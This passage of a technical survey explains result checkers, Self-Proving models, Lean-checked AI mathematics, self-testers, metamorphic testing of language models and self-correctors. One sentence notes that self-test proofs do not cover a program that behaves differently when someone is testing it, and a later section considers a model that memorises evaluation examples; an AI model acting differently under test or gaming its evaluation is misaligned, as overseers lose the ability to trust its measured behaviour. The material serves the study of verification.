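A certificate also does not help if the program never finishes. Bartsch and Goerigk claim that any plan that passes the checker is complete, but they do not claim that the expert system will always produce such a plan. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm strongly certifying if it halts on every input, and weakly certifying if it has to halt only on inputs that meet its stated requirements. They prove that programmers can make any deterministic program weakly certifying without slowing it by more than a constant factor. However,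 their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, and the main practical reason for using certificates is to avoid such a proof.

### Models that prove their answers

Soundness does not depend on how a program works, so the program can be a learned model. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average does not guarantee that this answer is correct. The paper proposes training a *Self-Proving model*, which gives an answer and then proves to a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. The proof may be a single message, like a certificate, or an interactive proof with several rounds of questions.

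The verifier is sound on every input, meaning that no model can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above a small number *s*, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier. The model's *verifiability*, β, is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer on an input drawn from a given distribution. The model is therefore right on at least a fraction β − *s* of those inputs. If the inputs change, or the supplier retrains the model, verifiability may fall and the verifier may reject more answers, but soundness stays the same.

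Amit and colleagues tested their methods on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 42, it is 6. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm supplies a certificate, the multipliers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The checker confirms that the sum equals 6 and that 6 divides both numbers. If a model answered 3, no whole-number multipliers could prove it, because every such combination of 30 and 42 is even. A model can also be accurate but bad at proving its answers. If it answered 6 but gave the multipliers 2 and −1, the sum would be 18 and the checker would reject the correct answer.

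The first of their two training methods, *Transcript Learning*, trains the model to reproduce exchanges that the verifier accepted. If an efficient program for producing the proofs exists, developers can run it to get these examples. Otherwise they may be able to choose a solution first and construct a problem that it solves. Suppose a model has to prove that a number *p* is prime using the prime factors of *p* − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, but developers can multiply primes together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 is 43, which is prime.

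In the second method, *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. A model that never convinces the verifier learns nothing this way, so Transcript Learning has to come first. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning eventually gives a model that convinces the verifier on nearly all inputs, but only under simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real networks.

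Developers have since widely adopted training with automatic verifiers. But this training does not guarantee any later answer unless the verifier also runs when the model is in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts machine-learning research, which has mainly used the prover and verifier for training, with Self-Proving models, where the verifier checks each answer.

Other researchers have varied this arrangement. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses learned verifiers, which might suit tasks where nobody can write a verifier by hand, although a learned verifier does not come with a proof of soundness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a fixed model chooses the answer and a second model learns to write a checkable proof of that answer.

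Occasionally a learned component is simple enough to prove correct for all inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) does this for small learned blocks that answer questions about chains of statements. Its proofs show that, under stated conditions, all 23 blocks that learned the task are right on chains of any length. Lean, a proof-checking program, confirmed nine of the proofs. Another block was right on all 3,000 random tests when it ran until its output settled. The proof check rejected it because the model reads the block's output earlier, when answers on chains of four or more statements are still wrong. The proofs assume that each block receives the right input from the language model, which the researchers could measure but not prove.

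In theory, Self-Proving models could handle any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* lists it as an open question how to certify models for tasks with an imprecise or incomplete specification.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

Language models already produce certificates for difficult results in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, and a checking program confirms that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and rules. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

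In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten long-standing problems. Quartz reported that the 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs that never use "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. The following month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to write and check the proof in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently" solved but still has to review the proof.

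On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, but OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more.

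Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors in a proof, and it applies the same checks to every attempt. Automatic checking matters more when a model makes thousands of attempts, because some of its wrong proofs will probably look convincing and human referees may miss a few.

A Lean proof does not show that a result is new or important, or how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. The group wants laboratories to supply formal proofs where possible, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA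 ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the group's advice was not an endorsement of the results.

More fundamentally, Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every *n* there is a number *p* such that *p* is greater than *n*, and *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Suppose someone instead writes that for every *n* there is a *p* such that, *if* *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Choosing *p* = 0 makes the "if" part false for every *n*, so this statement is true whether or not there are infinitely many twin primes. Lean would accept this short proof, even though it doesn't prove the conjecture.

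The risk is greater if one model both interprets the problem and writes the formal version. OpenAI did this for the ten August results, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If the model misunderstood a problem, the manuscript and the Lean proof could both contain the same misunderstanding. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. Alkassar and colleagues could prove that their arrays matched the graphs in their theorem because they had formal definitions of both. No such proof can connect a formal statement to what a mathematician had in mind, so someone who understands the problem has to read the statement and all the definitions it depends on.

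## Estimating how often a program errs without a trusted reference

Result checkers and certificates deal with one answer at a time. Someone who plans to use a program for thousands of answers may also want to know how often it is wrong. With reference answers, the user can run the program on random inputs and count the mistakes. A *self-tester* estimates the error rate without them. It runs the program on related random inputs and checks whether the outputs have the relation that correct outputs would have.

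Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) developed the method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, a paper they first presented in 1990.

### Two thresholds

Suppose a program *P* is meant to compute a function *f*. Its error rate is the probability that *P*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) when *x* comes from a stated distribution, usually the uniform one. The user chooses β, the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, defines an (ε<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub>)-self-tester as a randomized algorithm that runs *P* on inputs of its own choosing and meets two conditions for every *P*:

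- If the error rate is at most ε<sub>1</sub>, it outputs PASS with probability at least 1 − β.
- If the error rate is at least ε<sub>2</sub>, it outputs FAIL with probability at least 1 − β.

The definition allows either verdict if the error rate lies between the two thresholds. This gap is necessary because a limited number of trials cannot distinguish two almost equal rates. Even with reference answers, distinguishing an error rate of 1% from 2% at 99% confidence takes about 3,000 random inputs, and distinguishing 1% from 1.01% takes about 20 million.

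Warmbrand requires the tester to be "different", meaning that it must run faster than any correct program for *f*, not counting the time spent running *P*. Like the little-oh rule for result checkers, this rules out a tester that contains a second program for *f*. The tester must also be efficient, meaning that its total time, including the calls to *P*, is at most a constant multiple of *P*'s running time.

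### The linearity test

A function is linear in the sense used here if *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for all *x* and *y*. Taking the remainder of a number after division by *R* is an example, provided that one also adds the remainders modulo *R*. Each round of the Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test has three steps:

1. Choose *x* and *y* independently and uniformly at random.
2. Run *P* on *x*, on *y* and on *x* + *y*.
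3. Record a failure if *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) differs from *P*(*x* + *y*).

The check is simpler than the function. Magniez points out in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error* that the check takes only two additions, while computing a linear function takes a multiplication.

A program that is nearly always right will rarely fail the test. Each of the three inputs is uniformly random on its own, so if *P* errs at rate *e*, a round fails with probability at most 3*e*. The converse is less obvious, but for functions with a one-bit output, a short proof shows that a program that almost always satisfies the equation is wrong on few inputs, unless it computes some other linear function.

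In this Boolean case the input is a string of *n* bits. Strings are added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are the parities, each of which returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of positions are 1. The AND of two bits is not linear. It differs from the nearest parity, the one that always returns 0, on one of the four inputs, so its distance from linear is 1/4. Of the 16 possible pairs *x* and *y*, 6 fail the test.

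A round rejects with probability at least *d*, where *d* is the fraction of inputs on which *f* differs from the nearest linear function. Raskhodnikova (2020) proves this theorem in her lecture notes *Sublinear Algorithms* and credits it to a 1995 paper by Bellare, Coppersmith, Håstad, Kiwi and Sudan.

The proof represents the bit 0 as 1 and the bit 1 as −1, so adding bits becomes multiplying signs. A round accepts exactly when *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*)*f*(*x* + *y*) equals 1. This product is always 1 or −1, so if *A* is its average over all pairs, the probability of acceptance is 1/2 + *A*/2. The remaining step is to show that *A* is at most 1 − 2*d*.

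For each set *S* of bit positions, let χ<sub>*S*</sub> be the parity of those bits, and let *c*<sub>*S*</sub> be the average of *f*(*x*)χ<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*) over all inputs. The product is 1 where *f* and χ<sub>*S*</sub> agree and −1 where they differ, so *c*<sub>*S*</sub> is 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which they differ. The parity nearest to *f* therefore has the largest *c*<sub>*S*</sub>, which equals 1 − 2*d*.

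Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average of their product is 0. If we think of a function as a list of its 2<sup>*n*</sup> values, the 2<sup>*n*</sup> parities are therefore perpendicular directions in a space of 2<sup>*n*</sup> dimensions, so *f* is the sum of the terms *c*<sub>*S*</sub>χ<sub>*S*</sub>. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the *c*<sub>*S*</sub> add up to the average of *f*(*x*)<sup>2</sup>, which is 1.

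Substituting this sum for *f* in all three factors of the product makes *A* a sum over all choices of three sets *S*, *T* and *U*. Each choice contributes *c*<sub>*S*</sub>*c*<sub>*T*</sub>*c*<sub>*U*</sub> times the average of χ<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*)χ<sub>*T*</sub>(*y*)χ<sub>*U*</sub>(*x* + *y*). Since χ<sub>*U*</sub> is linear, χ<sub>*U*</sub>(*x* + *y*) equals χ<sub>*U*</sub>(*x*)χ<sub>*U*</sub>(*y*), so this average is the product of two averages, one of χ<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*)χ<sub>*U*</sub>(*x*) and one of χ<sub>*T*</sub>(*y*)χ<sub>*U*</sub>(*y*). Both are 1 if the three sets are the same, and otherwise at least one is 0. So *A* is the sum of the cubes of the *c*<sub>*S*</sub>. This is at most the largest *c*<sub>*S*</sub> times the sum of the squares, and that product is 1 − 2*d*. The test therefore accepts with probability at most 1 − *d* and rejects with probability at least *d*.

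For AND, the four values of *c*<sub>*S*</sub> are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. Their cubes add up to 1/4, so the test accepts with probability 5/8, which matches the 6 failures in 16.

The rejection probability thus lies between *d* and 3*d*. If 3% of a long series of rounds fail, the function differs from some linear function on roughly 1% to 3% of inputs. The number of rounds needed does not depend on *n*. A function that differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs passes 50 rounds with probability at most about 0.5%, even if its inputs are a thousand bits long. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) includes a formal version of the test and its analysis.

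For functions with other kinds of output, such as remainders, Don Coppersmith found a different argument. It defines a function *g* whose value at *x* is the most common value of *P*(*x* + *y*) − *P*(*y*) over all *y*. If the test fails rarely enough, nearly all *y* give that value, *g* is linear, and *g* agrees with *P* on most inputs, as Kiwi, Magniez and Santha summarise in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*.

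### Linear, but the wrong function

The linearity test shows that a program is close to some linear function, which may not be the right one. A program that always returns 0 passes every round, because 0 + 0 = 0. A remainder program that always returns twice the correct remainder, reduced modulo *R*, also passes every round.

A second test, the neighbour test, compares the program's answers on consecutive inputs. For remainders, it picks a random *z* and checks that *P*(*z* + 1) = *P*(*z*) + 1, again modulo *R*. The program that always returns 0 fails every time if *R* is larger than 1. Checking steps of 1 is enough because every whole number is a sum of ones, so a linear function's value at 1 determines all its other values. If *P* is close to a linear function with the wrong value at 1, almost every neighbour check fails, and a few rounds will detect the error.

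Ordinary multiplication of whole numbers doesn't need a neighbour test. The tester draws *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> from the numbers below 2<sup>*n*</sup> and sets *x* to their sum, subtracting 2<sup>*n*</sup> if the sum is 2<sup>*n*</sup> or more. When it subtracts 2<sup>*n*</sup>, *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*) + *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*) must exceed *P*(*x*, *y*) by exactly 2<sup>*n*</sup>*y*. The tester can compute 2<sup>*n*</sup>*y* by shifting the binary digits of *y*, and a program that multiplies by a number other than *y* fails this check.

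### A tester for modular multiplication

Modular multiplication computes the remainder when *xy* is divided by *R*, and is linear in *x* for fixed *y* and *R*. Warmbrand gives a tester for it with code from Ronitt Rubinfeld's thesis. The tester draws its numbers from 0 up to *R*2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 and wraps larger sums around. The length of this range is a multiple of *R*, so wrapping does not change any remainder.

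For example, with *R* = 7 and the range 0 to 111, a round might pick *y* = 5, *x*<sub>1</sub> = 60 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 80. The sum 140 wraps around to 28. The correct answers, which are remainders after division by 7, are 6 for 60 × 5, 1 for 80 × 5 and 0 for 28 × 5. They pass the test because 6 + 1 leaves remainder 0. A program that doubles every answer returns 5, 2 and 0, which also pass because 5 + 2 leaves remainder 0. In the neighbour test with *z* = 60, a correct program returns 6 for 60 × 5 and 4 for 61 × 5, and passes because 6 + 5 leaves remainder 4. The doubling program returns 5 and 1, and fails because 5 + 5 leaves remainder 3.

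The published thresholds are ε<sub>1</sub> = 1/864 and ε<sub>2</sub> = 1/16. The table shows the rounds for β = 0.01, a 1% chance of a wrong verdict.

| Test | Number of rounds | Rounds for β = 0.01 | Verdict is FAIL if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | 1152 ln(4/β) | About 6,900 | More than 1/144 of the rounds fail |
| Neighbour | 32 ln(4/β) | 192 | More than 1/4 of the rounds fail |

The tester runs the program about 21,000 times in total. A program that is wrong on one input in 864 fails at most one linearity round in 288, so it should have no more than about 24 failures, and the tester allows 47. A pass excludes only error rates of 1/16 or more, a threshold 54 times higher than 1/864, but that is enough for a self-corrector to compute right answers from the program.

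The neighbour limit of 1/4 suits a fixed *y*, where a wrong linear function fails nearly every round. But Warmbrand's code picks a new *y* each round, so it can miss a program that is wrong for only some values of *y*. Suppose a program always returns 0 for one tenth of the values of *y* and multiplies correctly for the rest. It never fails a linearity round and fails only about 10% of the neighbour rounds, so it will almost certainly pass. Its error rate is close to 10% for large *R*, well above 1/16. A neighbour limit below 10%, with more rounds to measure the failure rate accurately, would catch this program.

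### Polynomials and rounded arithmetic

Other families of functions also satisfy equations that a tester can check. If *f* is a polynomial of degree at most 2, then *f*(*x*) − 3*f*(*x* + *h*) + 3*f*(*x* + 2*h*) − *f*(*x* + 3*h*) = 0 for every *x* and *h*. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*², *x* = 1 and *h* = 2, the left side is 1 − 27 + 75 − 49 = 0. A polynomial of degree *d* satisfies a similar equation at *d* + 2 evenly spaced inputs. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the theory to polynomials. Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan then developed self-testers for polynomials in one variable that also work on a limited range of inputs. As with linear functions, a program that computes the wrong polynomial of the right degree satisfies the equation, so the tester also needs enough known values to identify the right one.

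On a real computer, the tester also has to allow for rounding. As with result checkers, a fixed allowance works badly because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers.

Any allowance raises Stanisław Ulam's question of whether a function that satisfies *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) only approximately must be close to one that satisfies it exactly. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that it must be if the discrepancy stays below a constant. Kiwi and colleagues used later versions of his result to build testers whose allowance grows with the input, but more slowly than the input itself.

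The answer to Ulam's question is no if the allowance is proportional to the input. The function *x* log<sub>2</sub>(*x* + 1) for positive *x* satisfies the equation to within twice the larger of *x* and *y*, but it is not close to any straight line, because its ratio to *x* is 1 at *x* = 1 and 10 at *x* = 1,023, and keeps growing. Magniez solved this with a different test for inputs between −*n* and *n*. His tester doubles a small *x* until its size is at least *n*/2, then compares the program's answer there with its answer for *x*, doubled the same number of times. This also doubles any error in the answer for *x* each time, so a fixed allowance is enough to detect errors on small inputs.

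The guarantee is looser than in the exact case. If the test allows an error of θ times the input and the program rarely fails it, then on most inputs the program's output differs from a linear function by at most 137θ times the input. The tester must also run the program on inputs up to eight times as large as the largest one the guarantee covers.

Testing whether a program computes *some* linear function or polynomial grew into the field of property testing. This field studies how to decide, from a small sample of a large object such as a program or a graph, whether the object has a property or is far from having it. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's paper the field's unofficial beginning, and dates its official beginning to papers by Rubinfeld and Sudan and by Goldreich and colleagues. The linearity test also became a component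 of probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading only a few symbols.

### What a pass leaves open

A self-tester estimates the error rate on the inputs it draws. Suppose a program for modular multiplication is wrong whenever *x* is below 1,000. A tester that draws 2,048-bit numbers will practically never pick such an *x*, but a user who works with such small numbers will get a wrong answer every time. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) studies testers that measure the error under an unknown distribution. These testers need samples from that distribution, so whoever runs them must have access to typical inputs.

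Programs with rare errors also pass. A program with the Pentium's error rate on random divisions, one in 9 billion, would almost certainly get through all 6,900 linearity rounds without a failure. Stricter thresholds are possible but require many more rounds. In Warmbrand's general tester, the number of linearity rounds is 72/ε<sub>2</sub> times ln(2/β), so excluding an error rate of one in a million at 99% confidence takes about 380 million rounds. With reference answers, 4.6 million random inputs would have a 99% chance of including at least one error at that rate.

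The proofs also assume that *P* computes a fixed function, so they don't cover a program that behaves differently when someone is testing it.

These limits apply to both hand-written and learned programs. The same 6,900 rounds can test a neural network trained to multiply modulo *R*. But self-testers need an equation that the right function satisfies and that few wrong functions come close to satisfying. Nobody has such an equation for finding tumours in scans or summarising a contract.

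### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers often know how a program's correct answers should relate to each other. In *metamorphic testing*, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect. For a program that squares numbers, *x* and −*x* should give the same answer. The linearity test has the same form, but it comes with a proof that a program that rarely fails the test is close to a linear function. Metamorphic relations usually have no such proof. A squaring program that only removes the minus sign passes every test of *x* against −*x*, although its answer is wrong for every whole number except −1, 0 and 1.

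The relation itself may also be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes relations as "guessed, mined, or crowd-sourced". It treats mathematical optimisation as a rare exception, because optimisation theory supplies provably valid relations, so a violation proves that something is wrong with the model.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. Most require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, a misspelling or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require it to change, for example after an added negation. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all well behind current models, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement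 follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related.

In about 560,000 tests, the average failure rate over the 36 relations was 18%. Rates for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. GPT-4 failed least often, at 14%, and Hermes 2 most often, at 21%. The highest rate came from a relation that swaps two names and expects the opposite answer; for example, "parent of" should become "child of".

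Many of these failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 of them by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Sometimes the change had altered the question too much, as when "capital" became "apitpul". In other cases both answers were right, but the automatic comparison treated them as different. For example, a model may answer "son" or "successor" when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing tool, puts the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

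The tests also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues checked the model's answers to the original inputs against the reference answers in the data. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake on the changed input. Some of the answers counted as wrong were probably acceptable, since the data listed only one right answer where several were possible. Another 11% of the tests failed even though the original answer was correct, which suggests a fault on the changed input that the reference answers alone would not have revealed.

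In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four newer systems that read uploaded files. They gave the systems the same content in four file formats, in 48,000 runs over four tasks. On average, the decision changed with the format in 41% of cases. For example, GPT-4o correctly gave two patients equal priority when it read their records as plain text, but when the same records came as a table, it gave one patient priority because of the patients' jobs. Zhang and colleagues also repeated runs without changing the format, and decisions were not stable in 45% of cases. Some of the differences between formats may therefore be ordinary variation from run to run.

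A violation is harder to fix in a language model than in ordinary software. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test usually leads a programmer to a specific place in the code, while the cause of a model's failure may be spread over billions of parameters. Developers can still use the failure rate to compare versions, and Cho and colleagues suggest repeating the tests after any change to the training, prompts or model to look for a significant rise. The comparison needs no reference answers, but it won't reveal an update that makes the model wrong more consistently, because consistent mistakes satisfy most of the relations.

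## Computing right answers with a partly faulty program

A program that passes a self-test is right on most inputs, but it may be wrong every time it runs on one of the others. A *self-corrector* can find the right answer for such an input without repairing the program. It runs the program on other, randomly chosen inputs and works out the answer from the results.

Warmbrand defines an ε-self-corrector for a function *f* as a randomized algorithm that can run the program *P*. If *P*'s error rate is at most ε, then for every input *x* the algorithm must output *f*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − β, where the user chooses β. This holds even for inputs on which *P* is always wrong.

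The method requires *f* to be *randomly self-reducible*, meaning that for any input *x*, one can generate a few inputs that are each uniformly random and then quickly compute *f*(*x*) from the values of *f* at those inputs. The generated inputs may depend on one another, but the distribution of each one must not depend on *x*. Otherwise *P*'s errors could be concentrated on the inputs that the corrector uses for a particular *x*.

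### Correcting modular multiplication

Modular multiplication gives the remainder of *xy* after division by *R*. Its self-corrector uses the same range of numbers as the self-tester, from 0 to *R*2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, and works as follows:

1. Choose *x*<sub>1</sub> at random from the range, and set *x*<sub>2</sub> so that *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> equals *x*, wrapping around if necessary. Split *y* into *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> in the same way.
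2. Run *P* on the pairs (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>), (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>), (*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) and (*x*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>), and add the four answers modulo *R*.
3. Do this 12 ln(1/β) times with new random numbers, and return the most common total.

Suppose *R* = 7, the range is 0 to 111, and the user wants the remainder of 60 × 5, which is 6. The corrector might split 60 into 80 and 92, which add up to 172 and wrap around to 60, and split 5 into 31 and 86. The remainders of the four products are 2, 6, 3 and 2. They add up to 13, which leaves remainder 6. If *P* is wrong on 60 × 5 itself, the result is still correct, because the corrector did not run *P* on that product.

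The two numbers in each of the four pairs are uniformly random and independent of each other. If *P*'s error rate is at most 1/16, the chance that at least one of the four answers is wrong is therefore at most 4/16, and the total is right with probability at least 3/4. This bound holds even though the four answers are not independent. Warmbrand overlooks the lack of independence in a simpler corrector that makes two calls to a program with error rate 1/8. He multiplies 7/8 by 7/8 to get 49/64, but the safe lower bound is again 3/4.

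For β = 0.01, the corrector needs 56 rounds and 224 calls to *P*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random sums, shows that the chance that half or more of *N* such rounds fail is at most e<sup>−*N*/8</sup>. For 56 rounds this is about 0.0009, well below the 0.01 the user asked for.

Making 224 calls is a lot of computation for one product, although the count does not grow with the length of the numbers being multiplied. A more accurate program needs far fewer calls. If *P* is wrong on one input in 1,000, each round fails with probability at most 1/250, and a majority of three rounds, which takes 12 calls, is wrong less than once in 20,000 times.

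The same argument works for any function with a random self-reduction. If the reduction uses *c* inputs and the program's error rate is at most 1/(4*c*), each round gives the right answer with probability at least 3/4. Warmbrand also lists integer multiplication, modular exponentiation, and matrix and polynomial multiplication over finite fields as examples.

### Why voting works here

Voting helps the self-corrector because each round draws new random inputs. For a fixed program, the rounds fail independently, each with probability at most 1/4, for every *x*. Running a deterministic program 56 times on the same input would give the same answer every time, so a vote could not correct a wrong answer.

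The earlier program for 2,048-bit numbers is wrong whenever *x* is below 1,000. If it is right otherwise, the self-corrector returns the right product even for small *x*, because it splits each one into two random numbers that are almost certainly far above 1,000.

Engineers have also used self-correctors against deliberate interference. An attacker who holds a smart device can disturb its processor with a voltage glitch, and a single faulty signature from a common version of the RSA cryptosystem can reveal the secret key. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (Erata, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) protects RSA and Kyber, a cryptosystem designed to withstand quantum computers, by replacing operations such as modular multiplication with randomly split versions and taking a majority vote of the results. The random splitting also reduced the leakage of secret numbers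 through the device's power consumption by two orders of magnitude.

### Polynomials

Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that polynomials have a simple random self-reduction. Suppose *f* is a polynomial of degree *d* in any number of variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime larger than *d* + 1. To find *f*(*x*), the corrector picks a random direction *r* and runs the program at the *d* + 1 points *x* + *r*, *x* + 2*r*, ..., *x* + (*d* + 1)*r*. Each point is uniformly random on its own, but they all lie on one line through *x*. Along that line *f* is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most *d*, so *d* + 1 values determine it. The corrector fits this polynomial and evaluates it at *x*.

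For example, let *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab* modulo 11, which has degree 2, and suppose the user wants *f*(3, 4), which is 1. With *r* = (2, 5), the three points are (5, 9), (7, 3) and (9, 8), where *f* is 1, 10 and 6. For degree 2, the value at *x* is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 3 − 30 + 6 = −21, which is 1 modulo 11. The formula is the equation that self-testers use for polynomials of degree 2, solved for *f*(*x*).

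Polynomials of higher degree require a more accurate program, because all *d* + 1 answers in a round have to be right. An error rate of 1/12 is low enough for degree 2, but degree 99 requires 1/400. The permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix is a polynomial of degree *n* in its entries, so correcting a program that computes it for 20 × 20 matrices requires 21 calls per round and an error rate of at most 1/84.

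### Searching for new reductions

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined random self-reducibility in 1984 to show that certain codes are hard to break on average if the problem behind them is hard in the worst case. Since then, experts have derived reductions by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) presents Bitween, a system that automates the search for them.

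Bitween starts from a program that computes the function, perhaps only approximately. It draws random numbers *x* and *r* and runs the program at *x*, *r*, *x* + *r*, *x* − *r* and *xr*. It then forms products of up to two or three of the resulting values and uses linear regression to look for an equation between these products that holds on every sample. Bitween removes the products with very small coefficients and fits the equation again, repeating this until no such products remain. Finally, it rounds the coefficients to simple fractions, and an algebra program checks whether the equation holds exactly.

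On a benchmark of 80 functions from mathematics and machine learning, this version found reductions for 43. In a second version, a language model suggests other inputs at which to run the program. For *f*(*x*) = e<sup>*x*²</sup>, the second version found that *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) = *f*(√(*x*² + *y*²)). With Claude Opus 4.1, it found reductions for 64 of the 80 functions (80%). Without Bitween's tools, the same model found reductions for 64%, and 172 of its proposed equations failed the algebra check, compared with 26 with the tools.

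One of the discoveries concerns the sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which many neural networks use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1. Bitween needed 15 samples to find

σ(*x*) = σ(*x* + *r*)(σ(*r*) − 1) / (2σ(*x* + *r*)σ(*r*) − σ(*x* + *r*) − σ(*r*)).

As far as Erata and colleagues know, this is the first random self-reduction for the sigmoid. Since 1/σ(*x*) − 1 equals e<sup>−*x*</sup>, the identity restates the familiar rule that dividing e<sup>−(*x*+*r*)</sup> by e<sup>−*r*</sup> gives e<sup>−*x*</sup>. For *x* = 0 and *r* = ln 3, both σ(*x* + *r*) and σ(*r*) are 3/4, and the formula correctly returns (−3/16)/(−6/16) = 1/2.

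The identity is exact, but the guarantee for self-correctors also requires inputs that are uniformly random over the whole domain, and the real numbers have no uniform distribution. Every interval of length 1 would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Erata and colleagues' definition requires a domain with a uniform distribution, but their experiments drew real numbers between −10 and 10. If *x* = 10 and *r* comes from that range, *x* + *r* lies between 0 and 20. Half of the calls then use inputs above 10, which an error rate measured between −10 and 10 does not cover. A program that is wrong everywhere above 10 would spoil half of the rounds.

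The calculation can also magnify rounding errors. At *r* = 10, σ(*r*) is so close to 1 that an error of one millionth in σ(*r*) changes the computed value of σ(1) by about 0.004.

Some of the equations also lack the required randomness. For softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the first version of Bitween found that adding the same *r* to both scores leaves the result unchanged. But this also leaves the difference between the scores unchanged, so a program that is wrong whenever they differ by 3 stays wrong for every *r*. The totals of 43 and 64 are therefore better read as counts of functions with a useful identity, not of programs that a self-corrector could provably correct.

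### Scoring a model on data it may have seen

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples kept out of its training data. When a model is trained on much of the internet, they often cannot be sure that those examples were excluded. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) examines what an evaluator can still find out in this case, and self-correctors are part of the answer.

In his basic setting, the developer and the evaluator receive the same labelled examples, drawn at random from the inputs that matter in use. The developer may build any model, including one that has memorised the examples. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs on those examples and has to estimate its average score over all inputs, such as its error rate or false positive rate.

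Apart from trivial scores, Talwar proves that this is possible only if a small number of inputs make up nearly all the use. Suppose 500 questions make up 98% of what passengers ask a transit agency's chatbot, and the examples include almost all of them. The evaluator can then check nearly everything passengers ask. Even if the model has memorised the price of a monthly pass, passengers who ask for it will still get the right answer. The remaining 2% adds at most two percentage points of uncertainty. Some real data are similarly concentrated. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 10,000 most common words make up nearly 93% of the text.

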